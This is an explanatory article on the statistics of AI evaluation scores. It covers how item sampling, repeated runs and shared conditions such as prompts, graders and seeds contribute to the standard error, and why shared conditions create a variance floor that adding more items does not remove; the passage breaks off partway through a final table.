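# When More Test Items or More Runs Stop Reducing the Uncertainty of an AI Evaluation's Mean Score

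## What a mean score estimates and where its uncertainty comes from

An AI evaluation tests an AI model using a set of questions or tasks, a way of presenting them to the model, and a way of grading its responses. Each question or task is an item, and the full set over which the evaluator averages is the suite. The headline result is usually a mean, such as the share of items the model got right, and a careful report includes an error bar, which gets shorter as the suite gets longer. Whether somebody else would get much the same score depends on what they change, though readers tend to assume they would if the bar is short. New items, a second attempt at the old ones, a reworded prompt, different graphics chips and another grader can all change the score, and a longer suite averages out only some of these changes.

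### From a table of passes to a standard error

Suppose a model attempts each of four items four times. Each attempt at an item is a run, and a grader marks it 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

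Each run column is a whole-suite run, meaning one attempt at every item. An evaluator who did only one run would have reported 50%, 75% or 25%, depending on chance, because language models pick their words partly at random. Setting the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero does not quite remove the variation. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

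Each row has a success rate, the probability that this model solves this item under stated conditions. Four runs give only a rough estimate of that rate, but for the arithmetic we treat the values in the right-hand column as the true rates.

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A pass-or-fail outcome with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is zero for items A and D and 0.1875 for B and C. The standard error is the standard deviation of the reported mean. It measures how far the mean would typically fall from its long-run value if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation. For N independent outcomes with the same variance, the variance of the mean is the variance of one outcome divided by N, so four times as many outcomes halve the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96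 standard errors to either side of the mean and relies on a normal approximation that needs many items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that such intervals are usually far too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks, but appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of items.

Dividing by N works only if the outcomes have zero covariance. Covariance is the average product of two outcomes' deviations from their means, and it is positive when the two tend to pass or fail together. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the covariances of all pairs. In the table, two runs of the same randomly chosen item have a covariance of 0.156, because a pass on the first run suggests that the item is easy and that the model will probably pass it again. The sixteen cells therefore provide much less information about how the model does on items of this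 sort than sixteen independent outcomes would.

### Splitting the variance between items and runs

By the law of total variance, when outcomes are grouped by item, their total variance equals the variance of the item averages plus the average variance within items. The four success rates (1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0) have a variance of 0.156 around their mean of 0.5. The average variance within items, which is the average of p(1 − p), is 0.094. The two add up to 0.25, the same variance as a fair coin toss, because a single run of a randomly chosen item succeeds half the time.

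Now draw N items at random from a large pool in which these four kinds are equally common, and run each item R times. Write B for the variance of success rates between items and W for the average variance within an item. Then

variance of the mean = (B + W/R) / N

The B part is item-sampling variance, which comes from which items were drawn. The W part is run-to-run variance. With 100 items and one run per item, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points. Four runs per item would lower it to 4.2 points, and infinitely many would lower it to 4.0. Running 400 different items once each, which takes the same number of attempts as four runs of 100 items, would lower it to 2.5.

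*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic paper that did much to bring these formulas into the field, works through an example in which the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In this example, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance of the mean by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

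How much of the total comes from differences between questions and how much from differences between attempts depends on both the suite and the model, and the mean does not reveal it. *New Report* (February 2026), a summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models' results on the table problems varied less between attempts at the same question, but more from question to question, than their results on the logic problems.

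### Three meanings of "again"

The standard error describes what would happen if the evaluator measured again, and "again" can mean at least three things.

If repeating the evaluation means using the same items, the mean score estimates the model's expected score on exactly those items, and only the model's answers vary. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, calls this benchmark accuracy. If repeating it means using new items of the same kind, the mean score estimates the expected score over the wider population of similar items, which the paper calls generalized accuracy.

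The usual error bar is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. NIST reports that the resulting interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy and valid for generalized accuracy. In terms of the formula above, the usual calculation with one run per item includes both B and W. This is correct for generalized accuracy, where the items could have been different. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so B should be left out, which lowers the standard error in the 100-item example from 5.0 points to 3.1. Running each item several times still improves precision somewhat for generalized accuracy, because it reduces the W part. NIST tested this on 22 models and three benchmarks, and also fitted mixed models, which are regressions that separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the items. The mixed models narrowed the intervals further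 but required extra assumptions.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of this contrast, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Every repetition on those problems gives an accuracy of exactly 50%, so benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, but the usual calculation still assigns each outcome the variance of a fair coin toss, 1/4.

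Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks people nearly always want generalized accuracy. The exceptions are cases where the specific questions matter, such as a driving test with a published question list or a famous open problem that people want solved. That seems right for most claims about ability, but generalized accuracy has its own weakness. It requires a population of items, and usually nobody has drawn the test items at random from one. Miller calls this "super-population" of questions hypothetical and unseen. An interval for generalized accuracy is only as good as the suite's resemblance to whatever the reader means by "similar items".

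The third meaning of "again" is broader. Another laboratory might use a different prompt template, different hardware or a different judge to grade the answers (often a language model), and still say it measured the same capability. Such settings, which are common to every item in an evaluation, are its conditions. If the target is a capability that should hold across all reasonable conditions, the evaluator's choice of conditions is a source of error, just as the choice of items is.

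Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, writes out the variance for this target. Reduced to items, prompts and runs, with N items, V prompt wordings and R runs of each combination, it looks like this:

variance of the mean = item/N + prompt/V + item-by-prompt/(N·V) + run/(N·V·R)

Each word stands for the variance from that source, and "item-by-prompt" covers the case where a wording helps on some items and hurts on others. An evaluator who uses a single wording has V = 1, so the prompt term keeps its full size however large N and R are. Suppose a model's expected score varies across equally sensible wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 10,000 items from the pool above and one run each, the ordinary standard error is half a point, but the standard error for this third target is still just over 3 points.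 In Messing's simulations, 95% intervals that left out the prompt and judge terms missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around a mean that the choice of prompt and judge had already shifted.

Few evaluations try to estimate this target, but they can still be clear that they don't. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values with 225 short scenarios, states that its intervals cover only item-sampling variance and that variation between prompts is outside its scope.

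### The same spread, error or description

B is the clearest example of why whether a quantity counts as error depends on the target. Its value in the data is the same for both targets, but it counts as uncertainty only for generalized accuracy, because another draw of items would have given another mean. For benchmark accuracy, B just describes how much the suite's items vary in difficulty for this model.

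The same interval can be too narrow for one target and too wide for another. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. Pooling all 495 outcomes per model and treating them as independent gave the typical model an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for those 99. Similarly, in the little table, pooling 400 outcomes from 100 items gives a standard error of 2.5 points, when the right figure is 4.2 for new items and 1.5 for the same ones.

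A published interval can change solely because its target and resampling method changed. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), which compares ways of combining the scores that reward models give to reasoning steps, reports an average difference of 0.096. Its interval was 0.063 to 0.135 in an earlier version and 0.085 to 0.109 in a later one. The later version uses no better data, but its calculation holds the reward models and the two benchmarks fixed and resamples only the questions. *StrictPRMBench* itself attributes the change to the different target and resampling method.

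The same thing happens with conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data in which three language models grade 120 pieces of student writing. It reports a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the pieces. With four prompt wordings and all three graders, the coefficient is 0.98 if the claim concerns only the judgement of those three graders, and 0.93 if they stand for any capable model. It is lower for the broader claim because disagreement between graders about particular pieces then counts as error, rather than as part of what the scores measure.

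With real data the gap can be much larger. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 benchmarks for AI agents, in which a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. On the same kind of coefficient, rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold) scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models, which should hold when the scaffold changes, scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the coefficients for models by at most about 0.10.

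### Comparing two models on the same items

Most evaluations exist to compare models, which requires a different variance calculation. In a paired comparison, models A and B attempt the same items, and the evaluator averages the differences between their scores on each item. The variance of this average difference is the variance of A's mean score plus the variance of B's, minus twice their covariance. If the same items are hard for both models, the covariance is positive and the variation from shared difficulty cancels. In Miller's example, the two models' item scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, so pairing halves the variance of the difference. The paper gives the reduction as one third, which is an arithmetic error.

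Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. If the analysis ignores the pairing, two models must differ by 11 points before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The combination lowers the threshold this far because pairing removes the variance due to shared difficulty, and much of what remains is run-to-run variance, which averaging can remove.

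Pairing does not eliminate item-sampling variance, though. In another of Wang's examples, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions that are unrelated to each other. There is no randomness in the models' answers, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is better on those 100 questions, but its lead of two is very weak evidence that it would do better on other questions, because the number right would typically vary by five from one set of questions to the next.

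The effects of conditions also cancel only partly. A prompt that raises both models' scores by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged, but a prompt that suits one model better changes the difference by the size of that advantage. The advantage affects every item to some extent.

### What more items and more runs can reach

So the useful question about an error bar is which parts of the variance fall with more items, which fall with more runs, and which fall with neither. For an evaluation under one set of conditions, the formulas give this much:

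| Source of variance | More items | More runs of the same items |
|---|---|---|
| Which items the suite contains | falls | stays |
| How the model happens to answer | falls | falls |
| Conditions common to every item | stays | stays |

A variance floor is a part of the variance that remains no matter how many items, or how many runs, an evaluator adds. Item-sampling variance is a floor for an evaluator who adds only runs, but adding new items removes it. Variance from conditions remains even when the evaluator adds both. The simplest example of such a floor is in the shared-rate model, where every outcome depends on one success rate, drawn at random once.

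The second row also rests on the assumption that the chance element in one answer is independent of the chance element in another. Wang notes that this holds for the random seed behind each answer but not for the seed used in training the model, because one training seed affects all the items together. Such a shared influence is hard to detect from a single evaluation. All sixteen cells of the table at the start came from the same trained model, prompt and grader, so any shift these caused is in every cell, and no calculation on those cells can recover its size.

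## How one shared success rate creates a variance floor

The shared-rate model draws one success rate at random for the whole evaluation, then draws each outcome at that rate. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin once to choose between two prompt templates, and its model passes 60% of items under one template and 80% under the other. The average over the coin toss is 70%. With 10,000 items, though, the mean score will be very close to either 60% or 80%, and with a million items it will be closer still. As an estimate of the 70% average, it will be off by about ten points however many items the laboratory adds.

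Real conditions seldom make a difference that large, but the same algebra applies to small differences and gives the exact point at which more items stop helping.

### Exchangeable outcomes and de Finetti's theorem

A single shared success rate follows from the weak assumption that outcomes are exchangeable. Outcomes are exchangeable if every reordering of the same results is equally probable, so that pass, pass, fail has the same probability as fail, pass, pass. Independent outcomes with a common success rate are exchangeable. The outcomes in the coin-toss example are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, because one pass makes the 80% template more likely and so raises the probability of a second pass from 70% to 71.4%. If an evaluator draws items at random from a large pool, the outcomes are exchangeable even when some items are much harder than others, because a hard item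 is as likely to be drawn first as last.

In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of passes and failures has this two-stage structure. There is always some probability distribution of rates between 0 and 1 such that the sequence behaves as if chance first drew a rate φ from it, and then made each outcome a pass with probability φ, independently of the rest. For any particular sequence of m outcomes with s passes,

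probability of the sequence = average over φ of φ^s × (1 − φ)^(m − s)

Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, proves the theorem using the mean score. The square of the mean expands into products of pairs of outcomes. Pairs that use the same outcome twice become a negligible share as m grows, and exchangeability gives all other pairs the same expected value, which is the probability that two outcomes both pass. Cubes and higher powers work the same way with three or more outcomes. Together, these expected values determine the distribution that the mean score approaches, which is the distribution of φ. So φ is the score the evaluation would settle on if it went on forever, and the items need not be equally hard.

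The theorem needs an infinite sequence. Two exchangeable outcomes can be such that exactly one always passes, but no shared rate could produce them, because outcomes with a shared rate never have a negative correlation. This hardly matters when the suite is a small part of a large pool. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) bounded how far the first k of n exchangeable outcomes can be from a mixture of independent ones. For pass-or-fail outcomes the bound is 4k/n, so with 500 items from a pool of 100,000, no event's probability differs between the two by more than 0.02.

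The theorem holds whether or not φ varies. If the outcomes are independent, φ has the same value every time. There is a variance floor only if φ could have taken a different value, and no theorem about the order of outcomes can establish that for a real evaluation.

### Deriving the floor

Suppose m outcomes share a success rate φ with mean μ and variance Var(φ). With one run per item, m is the number of items.

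Before anyone knows φ, a single outcome is a pass with probability μ, so its variance is μ(1 − μ). Two different outcomes both pass with probability φ² once φ has its value, and therefore with the average of φ² overall. Their covariance is this average minus μ², which is exactly Var(φ). Dividing by the variance of a single outcome gives the correlation between any two outcomes in the same evaluation, which is the intraclass correlation for that group:

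ρ = Var(φ) / [μ(1 − μ)]

The variance of the sum of the outcomes contains m single variances and m(m − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders. Adding them and dividing by m² gives

variance of the mean = μ(1 − μ) × [1/m + ((m − 1)/m) × ρ]

As the number of items grows without limit, 1/m goes to zero and (m − 1)/m goes to one, so the variance of the mean score approaches μ(1 − μ)ρ, which equals Var(φ). The standard error therefore never falls below the standard deviation of the shared rate. In the coin-toss example, both rates lie 10 points from the average, so the floor is 10 points.

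The law of total variance leads to the same result in a form that is easier to read:

variance of the mean = [average of φ(1 − φ)]/m + Var(φ)

The first part is the scatter of the outcomes around φ, and the number of items divides only this part.

In *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, Buzbas and Devezer (2026) derived this floor for replication studies in science, not for AI. Each outcome is an attempt to replicate an experimental result, judged either "replicated" or "not replicated". A theory rarely specifies every detail of the experiment that should test it, so researchers have to choose the participants, stimuli and instruments. In their account, φ is the rate at which the result replicates under one set of these choices, and μ is the average of φ over all the sets the theory allows.

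They explain the floor by comparing it to a thermometer's calibration error. Averaging many readings from one thermometer gives a very precise figure for what it shows, but can't establish whether it runs hot or cold. Every reading contains the same calibration error, so the average does too.

In their calculations, Buzbas and Devezer give φ a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Any other distribution with some spread would also produce a floor. To show this, they replace the Beta distribution with a φ that is either μ + δ or μ − δ, with equal probability. The variance of φ, and therefore the floor, is then δ². The coin-toss example is this case with δ = 0.10.

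The same algebra applies to AI benchmarks in which one language model grades every answer. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) observes that the error from a judge's bias towards particular AI systems does not depend on the number of items, so only more judges can reduce it. Anand describes the algebra as standard.

### What correlated outcomes are worth

It is standard because survey statisticians worked it out long ago. Interviewing five people from one household gives less information about a city than interviewing five strangers, because people who live together tend to resemble each other. The factor by which this raises the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in the group and ρ the correlation between two of them. The statistician Leslie Kish named it the design effect in 1965. Dividing the number of outcomes by the design effect gives the effective number,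 the number of independent outcomes that would have the same variance:

effective number = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

This equals m when ρ = 0, but it can't exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive, because the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to m when m is large.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) credit Kish and the statistician William Cochran and apply this formula to a different group, a language model's repeated attempts at one item. They add two facts that hold for any group. The effective number reaches half its limit at about 1/ρ outcomes. One more outcome adds about (1 − ρ)/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]² to the effective number, so well beyond 1/ρ, multiplying the number of outcomes by ten cuts what each further one adds to about a hundredth.

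Buzbas and Devezer apply the formula to two large replication projects. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology repeated 100 published studies and reported that 36% replicated. If ρ were 0.10, those 100 replications would be equivalent to about 9 independent ones. A later project, SCORE, replicated 274 results, which at the same ρ would be equivalent to about 10 independent replications, a gain of less than one before rounding.

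They also show that such correlations can make the likely ranges for two very different results overlap. Suppose one result replicates 80% of the time on average and another 20% of the time, and each gets 50 replication attempts. With ρ = 0, the observed share of successes would fall between 70% and 90% for the first in 95% of cases, and between 10% and 30% for the second. With ρ = 0.15, the ranges widen to 46% to 100% and 0% to 54%.

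These figures should not be carried over to AI. Buzbas and Devezer chose ρ = 0.10 as a hypothetical value, and it is a large one. At a mean of 36%, it implies a shared rate with a standard deviation of 15 points. They also say that real replication projects do not follow the shared-rate model, because each laboratory makes its own choices, so the figure of 9 is what the projects would be worth if they did. An AI evaluation is arguably closer to the shared-rate model than the studies for which they wrote it, because one trained model answers every item, usually with one prompt template and one grader. How much the shared rate varies is uncertain.

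### A shared rate that varies by two points

Suppose a model's average score over all reasonable conditions is 70%, and the conditions of any one evaluation shift that score with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Then μ(1 − μ) is 0.21 and Var(φ) is 0.0004, so ρ is about 0.0019 and the effective number cannot exceed 525.

The table shows the standard error an evaluator would compute by treating the outcomes as independent, alongside the true standard error of the mean score as an estimate of μ. The last column gives the share of ordinary 95% intervals that would contain μ if φ is normally distributed.

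| Items | Standard error if independent | True standard error | Effective number | "95%" intervals containing μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 5.0 points | 84 | 93% |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points | 256 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 2.1 points | 475 | 45% |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 2.0 points | 520 | 16% |

At 100 items, the shared variation hardly matters, and the ordinary error bar is about 8% too short. At 5,000 items, the error bar is less than a third of the correct length and misses μ more than half the time. Between those two sizes, the computed standard error falls about sevenfold, but the true standard error falls by only a little more than half. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 items costs ten times as much and reduces the true standard error by a tenth of a point.

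The two parts of the variance are equal at 1/ρ − 1 items, which is 524 here. With more items than that, variation in the shared success rate adds more to the variance than the scatter of individual outcomes does. The crossover falls quickly as the shared rate varies more. It comes at about 8,400 items when the rate's standard deviation is half a point, about 2,100 when it is 1 point, and about 80 when it is 5 points. An evaluator can therefore usually ignore a standard deviation of 1 point with 200 items, but not with 20,000.

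Even a correlation of 0.0019 between items can create a variance floor. If the first item is a pass, the probability that the second passes rises from 70% to 70.06%, a change too small to notice by looking at pairs of items. But 5,000 items form about 12.5 million pairs. The number of covariances in the sum grows with the square of the number of items, while the number of individual variances grows only in proportion to it. In a large enough suite, the covariances therefore contribute more to the total than the variances do, however small each covariance is.

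The value of ρ also depends on the mean score. If the average were 95% instead of 70%, the same 2 points of shared variation would make ρ about 0.0084 and cap the effective number at 119. The cap would be lower because independent outcomes vary less at 95%, so fewer of them are enough to match a standard error of 2 points, not because the items are less informative about μ in absolute terms. Since the floor is 2 points in both cases, the standard deviation of the shared rate is a more useful figure to report than ρ or the effective number.

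### What the argument depends on

The mean score still converges at the ordinary speed on φ, the model's success rate under the conditions the evaluator used. Buzbas and Devezer accept this, and the floor exists only for someone who wants to know μ. They argue that replication researchers want μ, because people who report that a result replicates 36% of the time mean to describe the result, not one particular series of experiments that might have gone quite differently.

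In AI, some claims are about φ and others are about μ. A company that will use a model with one fixed prompt needs to know φ, so for its purpose the choice of prompt creates no floor. But a claim that one training method produces models that are better at mathematics than another's is about μ, because it should still hold with a new training seed. μ is an average over a population of seeds or wordings, so if nobody can say which wordings count as reasonable, neither μ nor its floor has a definite value.

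A single evaluation cannot show how far φ lies from μ, because the scatter of its outcomes depends only on φ. Buzbas and Devezer tried to estimate μ and ρ together from a single count of successes in 100 replications. When they started by treating all values of μ and ρ as equally probable, the resulting distributions for μ after 99 successes and after 1 success overlapped by 36%. A different starting assumption that gives extreme values more probability cut the overlap to 7%. Most of the apparent ability to distinguish the two cases therefore came from the assumption.

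The derivation assumed that every pair of outcomes has the same correlation, which no real suite will satisfy. Bay and Yearick show that this assumption isn't needed. If the outcomes have a common success rate, the variance formula holds for any pattern of correlations, with ρ as the average over all pairs. A floor requires only that this average stays above zero as the suite grows. When success rates differ between items, the same reasoning works with covariances. A single pass-or-fail outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, so the individual variances contribute at most 1/(4m) to the variance of the mean. That contribution shrinks to zero as m grows, so any variance that remains in the limit is the average covariance between pairs.

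Some correlations between items don't meet this condition, so they don't create a floor. Suppose a test has ten items about each passage, with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes on the same passage and none between outcomes on different passages. The variance of the mean is then 5.5 times what it would be if all outcomes were independent. It still approaches zero as the evaluator adds passages, because a growing share of the item pairs come from different passages and are uncorrelated.

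A condition that affects every item creates a variance floor only if it changes the suite's expected mean. Suppose there are two equally likely prompt wordings. One raises the success rate by 4 points on algebra items and lowers it by 4 points on geometry items, and the other does the reverse. If the suite is half algebra and half geometry, the choice of wording changes the success rate on every item but doesn't change the expected mean, because the positive covariances within each subject cancel the negative ones between subjects.

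The formula also assumes that μ and ρ stay fixed as the number of items, m, grows. Buzbas and Devezer point out that enlarging a replication programme can change both, and that recruiting more varied sites tends to raise ρ. Similarly, a benchmark that grows from 500 school-level problems to 5,000 problems of all kinds now measures something different, and it may have become more or less sensitive to the prompt. The floor for the small benchmark is then a poor guide to the floor for the large one.

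More draws of the shared rate do lower the floor, just as more wordings shrink the prompt term in Messing's formula. Suppose the evaluator divides m items equally and at random among J conditions, each with its own independently drawn rate. The variance of the mean becomes

variance of the mean = [average of φ(1 − φ)]/m + Var(φ)/J

so the variance floor is J times smaller. In the 2-point example, 5,000 items under one condition give a standard error of 2.1 points. The same 5,000 items, with 1,250 under each of four conditions, give 1.2 points, and with 200 under each of 25 conditions they give 0.8. The evaluator has not paid for a single extra answer, although setting up 25 conditions may be expensive when each one means training a model again.

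The draws have to be independent. Four paraphrases by the same person may all share that person's habits, and four judges built on the same underlying model may share its preferences. If the rates are correlated, the design-effect formula applies to them too, and adding conditions can only reduce the variance to a floor, just as adding items did.

In the extreme case, each item has its own separately drawn rate, so J equals m. Buzbas and Devezer treat this as a second model, the independent-rates model. With one run per item, its variance is μ(1 − μ)/m, which does not depend on ρ and has no floor, since it approaches zero as items are added.

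## Why separate item difficulties do not create that floor

A model may solve one programming problem on every attempt and another on one attempt in twenty. These differences create no floor, even though they are far larger than the 2-point shift that made 5,000 items worth only 475 independent ones. Easy and hard items offset each other in the average, and the offsetting gets more exact as the suite grows.

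### A separate rate for every item

In the independent-rates model, each item has its own rate φ, drawn separately from the same distribution, and the evaluator runs it k times. The formula ρ = Var(φ) / [μ(1 − μ)] still holds, but ρ is now the correlation between two runs of the same item, and runs of different items are uncorrelated.

The earlier formula for randomly drawn items, (B + W/R)/N, already covers this case, with k in place of R and m in place of N. The variance between items, B, is Var(φ), or μ(1 − μ)ρ. The average variance within an item, W, is the average of φ(1 − φ). Since the average of φ² is μ² + Var(φ), W equals μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), and so

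variance of the mean = μ(1 − μ) × [(1 − ρ)/k + ρ] / m

The bracket can't exceed 1, so the variance goes to zero as items are added, whatever ρ is. Unlimited runs of the same items remove only the first part of the bracket and leave μ(1 − μ)ρ/m, the item-sampling variance.

Buzbas and Devezer derive a slightly more general version, in which the number of runs differs between items and the average of 1/k replaces 1/k. Uneven repetition wastes runs. If half the items get one run and half get nine, the average is five runs per item, but the mean score is only as precise as with 1.8 runs of each.

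The covariances behave as they did for items grouped by passage. Five runs of 500 items give about 3.1 million pairs of outcomes. Only 0.16% of those pairs are two runs of the same item, and doubling the number of items halves that share.

### Forty points of spread against two

If the mean is 70% and item rates have a standard deviation of 40 points, ρ is about 0.76. This is realistic, since Zhou and colleagues measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs of the same programming problem. The table compares the standard errors, in percentage points, for this case and the earlier one, in which a single shared rate had a standard deviation of 2 points.

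| Items | Separate rates (40-point spread), one run | Separate rates (40-point spread), unlimited runs | Shared rate (2-point spread), one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.05 | 1.79 | 2.86 |
| 5,000 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 2.10 |
| 50,000 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.01 |

At 500 items, the shared rate already produces a larger standard error than the separate item difficulties do, with a twentieth of the spread. At 50,000 items, its standard error is about ten times as large as theirs. If the shared rate had the 40-point spread, its standard error would be 40 points in every row.

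With 500 items, unlimited runs would lower the standard error only from 2.05 to 1.79 points. Adding about 160 items, each run once, would have the same effect.

### Why the spread drops out with one run per item

With k = 1, the bracket is (1 − ρ) + ρ = 1, which leaves the ordinary binomial formula, μ(1 − μ)/m. The variance is the same whether every item has a 70% success rate or 70% of the items are trivial and the rest impossible.

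This looks odd until one holds the items fixed. If the suite consists of N particular items with rates p₁ to p_N, only the model's answers vary, and each outcome has variance p(1 − p). So

variance of the mean = [sum of p(1 − p) over the items] / N²

The same quantity equals [p̄(1 − p̄) − s²]/N, where p̄ is the average rate and s² is the variance of the rates around it. *Poisson Trials*, in the online mathematics encyclopedia MathWorld, gives the equivalent formula for the number of passes. Because s² is subtracted, differences in difficulty make the mean of a fixed suite less variable than the binomial formula implies. The result of an item that the model nearly always passes varies little. For example, two items with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 have variances of 0.09 and 0.25, a total of 0.34, while two items at 0.7 have a total of 0.42.

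For the 500 items above, the standard error for the fixed suite is 1.00 point, about half the binomial figure of 2.05. Drawing the items at random adds item-sampling variance of s²/N, exactly the amount by which the spread in item difficulties had reduced the binomial variance. In squared points, the runs contribute 1.0 and the draw of items contributes 3.2, for a total of 4.2, the square of 2.05. A wider spread would shift variance from the runs to the draw of items without changing the total.

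### Less than binomial, more than binomial

*A Probabilistic Scheme with Uniform Correlation Structure* (Calabrese, 2013) describes early statistical work on these two effects. Siméon Denis Poisson considered series of trials in which the probability of success varies within each series but has the same average in every series. In 1876, Wilhelm Lexis considered the reverse case, in which the probability is constant within each series but differs between series. In an AI evaluation, a trial corresponds to an item and a series to a run of the whole suite.

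If the pass probabilities in n trials have mean p and variance σ², the binomial formula gives the number of passes a variance of np(1 − p). The variance is smaller in Poisson's case, at np(1 − p) − nσ². It is larger in Lexis's case, at np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)σ², according to Weisstein's *Lexis Trials*. With 500 items, a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the variance is 105 under the binomial formula, 104.8 in Poisson's case and 204.8 in Lexis's. The same spread in probabilities changes the variance 499 times as much in Lexis's case, where all the items share the variation.

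In real evaluations, success probabilities probably vary both between items and between conditions. Calabrese shows that when probabilities vary both within and between series, the variation between series has the larger effect once the series are long enough. With a 40-point spread between items and a 2-point spread between conditions, the two effects are equal at about 400 items.

Repeated scores on a suite of 300 such items under different conditions would typically agree more closely than the binomial formula predicts, even though the conditions do shift the scores. Calabrese proposes a test that compares the observed spread with the binomial variance, which would tend to miss this shift. It would be better to compare the spread with the sum of p(1 − p) divided by N², but that requires knowing how much the items' rates differ.

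### What one run per item cannot reveal

If a model passes 350 of 500 items on a single run of the whole suite, every item might have a 70% pass rate, or the model might always solve 350 items and never solve the other 150. If the items are random draws, both possibilities give every pattern of passes and failures the same probability, so no analysis of those 500 outcomes alone can tell them apart. In Buzbas and Devezer's thermometer comparison, this is like reading many different thermometers once each, which can't show whether they are sound or badly miscalibrated in different directions.

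Running each item twice is enough to estimate the spread of item difficulties. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, explain this with coins of unknown bias. If someone flips every coin twice and the four results are equally common, nearly all the coins must be close to fair, because a mixture of biased coins would give more double heads and double tails.

For the 500 items, the expected results of two runs are very different:

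| Result of two runs | Every item at 70% | Item rates with a 40-point spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 49% of items | 65% of items |
| Pass one | 42% | 10% |
| Fail both | 9% | 25% |

The share of items passed both times estimates the average of φ², and subtracting the square of the mean score gives an estimate of Var(φ). Tian and colleagues show that t runs of each item give information only about the averages of φ, φ² and so on up to the t-th power. The variance formula needs only the first two, so two runs are enough. More runs make the estimate more precise and reveal more of the shape of φ's distribution.

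No number of runs can show whether a shared rate would have been different under another condition. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) give an example in which chance sets the rate for a whole sequence at either 0.3 or 0.7. Someone who sees one sequence with 70% ones can't tell whether the rate had to be 0.7 or could have been 0.3. Ramdas and colleagues call testing for this "futile", even with an endless sequence.

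Buzbas and Devezer say the shared-rate and independent-rates models can be told apart once there are several experiments with several outcomes each. This is of limited help for an AI evaluation. A second run shows whether items have their own rates, which they nearly always do, but it takes place under the same conditions as the first.

A shared shift can be detected only by comparing scores across other, independently chosen conditions, and the number of conditions limits how precisely it can be estimated. Kishore's simulated data contain 7,200 ratings on a scale from 0 to 5, but only four prompt wordings. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 0.32 to 0.33 scale points between runs, but 0.13 to 1.0 between prompt wordings. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings for a more stable estimate.

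Wang's appendix compares two ways to estimate run-to-run variance. One uses the spread of several whole-suite means. The other takes the disagreement between runs on each item, averages it over items and divides by N. The two estimates have the same expected value if chance acts on each item separately. If something that changes between whole-suite runs affects many items together, as a new training seed does, only the spread of the means includes the shared part. A gap between the two estimates is therefore evidence of a shared shift, but the spread of a few means is a very noisy measure. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 items, the estimate based on whole-suite means had about 500 times the variance of the item-level one.

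### Conditions, items and runs in one formula

Both models are special cases of a design in which an evaluator runs N items under each of J conditions, R times each. Statisticians call such a design crossed, because every item meets every condition. Each outcome is then the overall mean plus four deviations, and the variance of the mean score is

σ²(condition)/J + σ²(item)/N + σ²(item by condition)/(JN) + σ²(run)/(JNR)

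| Term | What varies | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | the average success rate over all items, from one condition to another | more conditions |
| Item | an item's average success rate over all conditions, from one item to another | more items |
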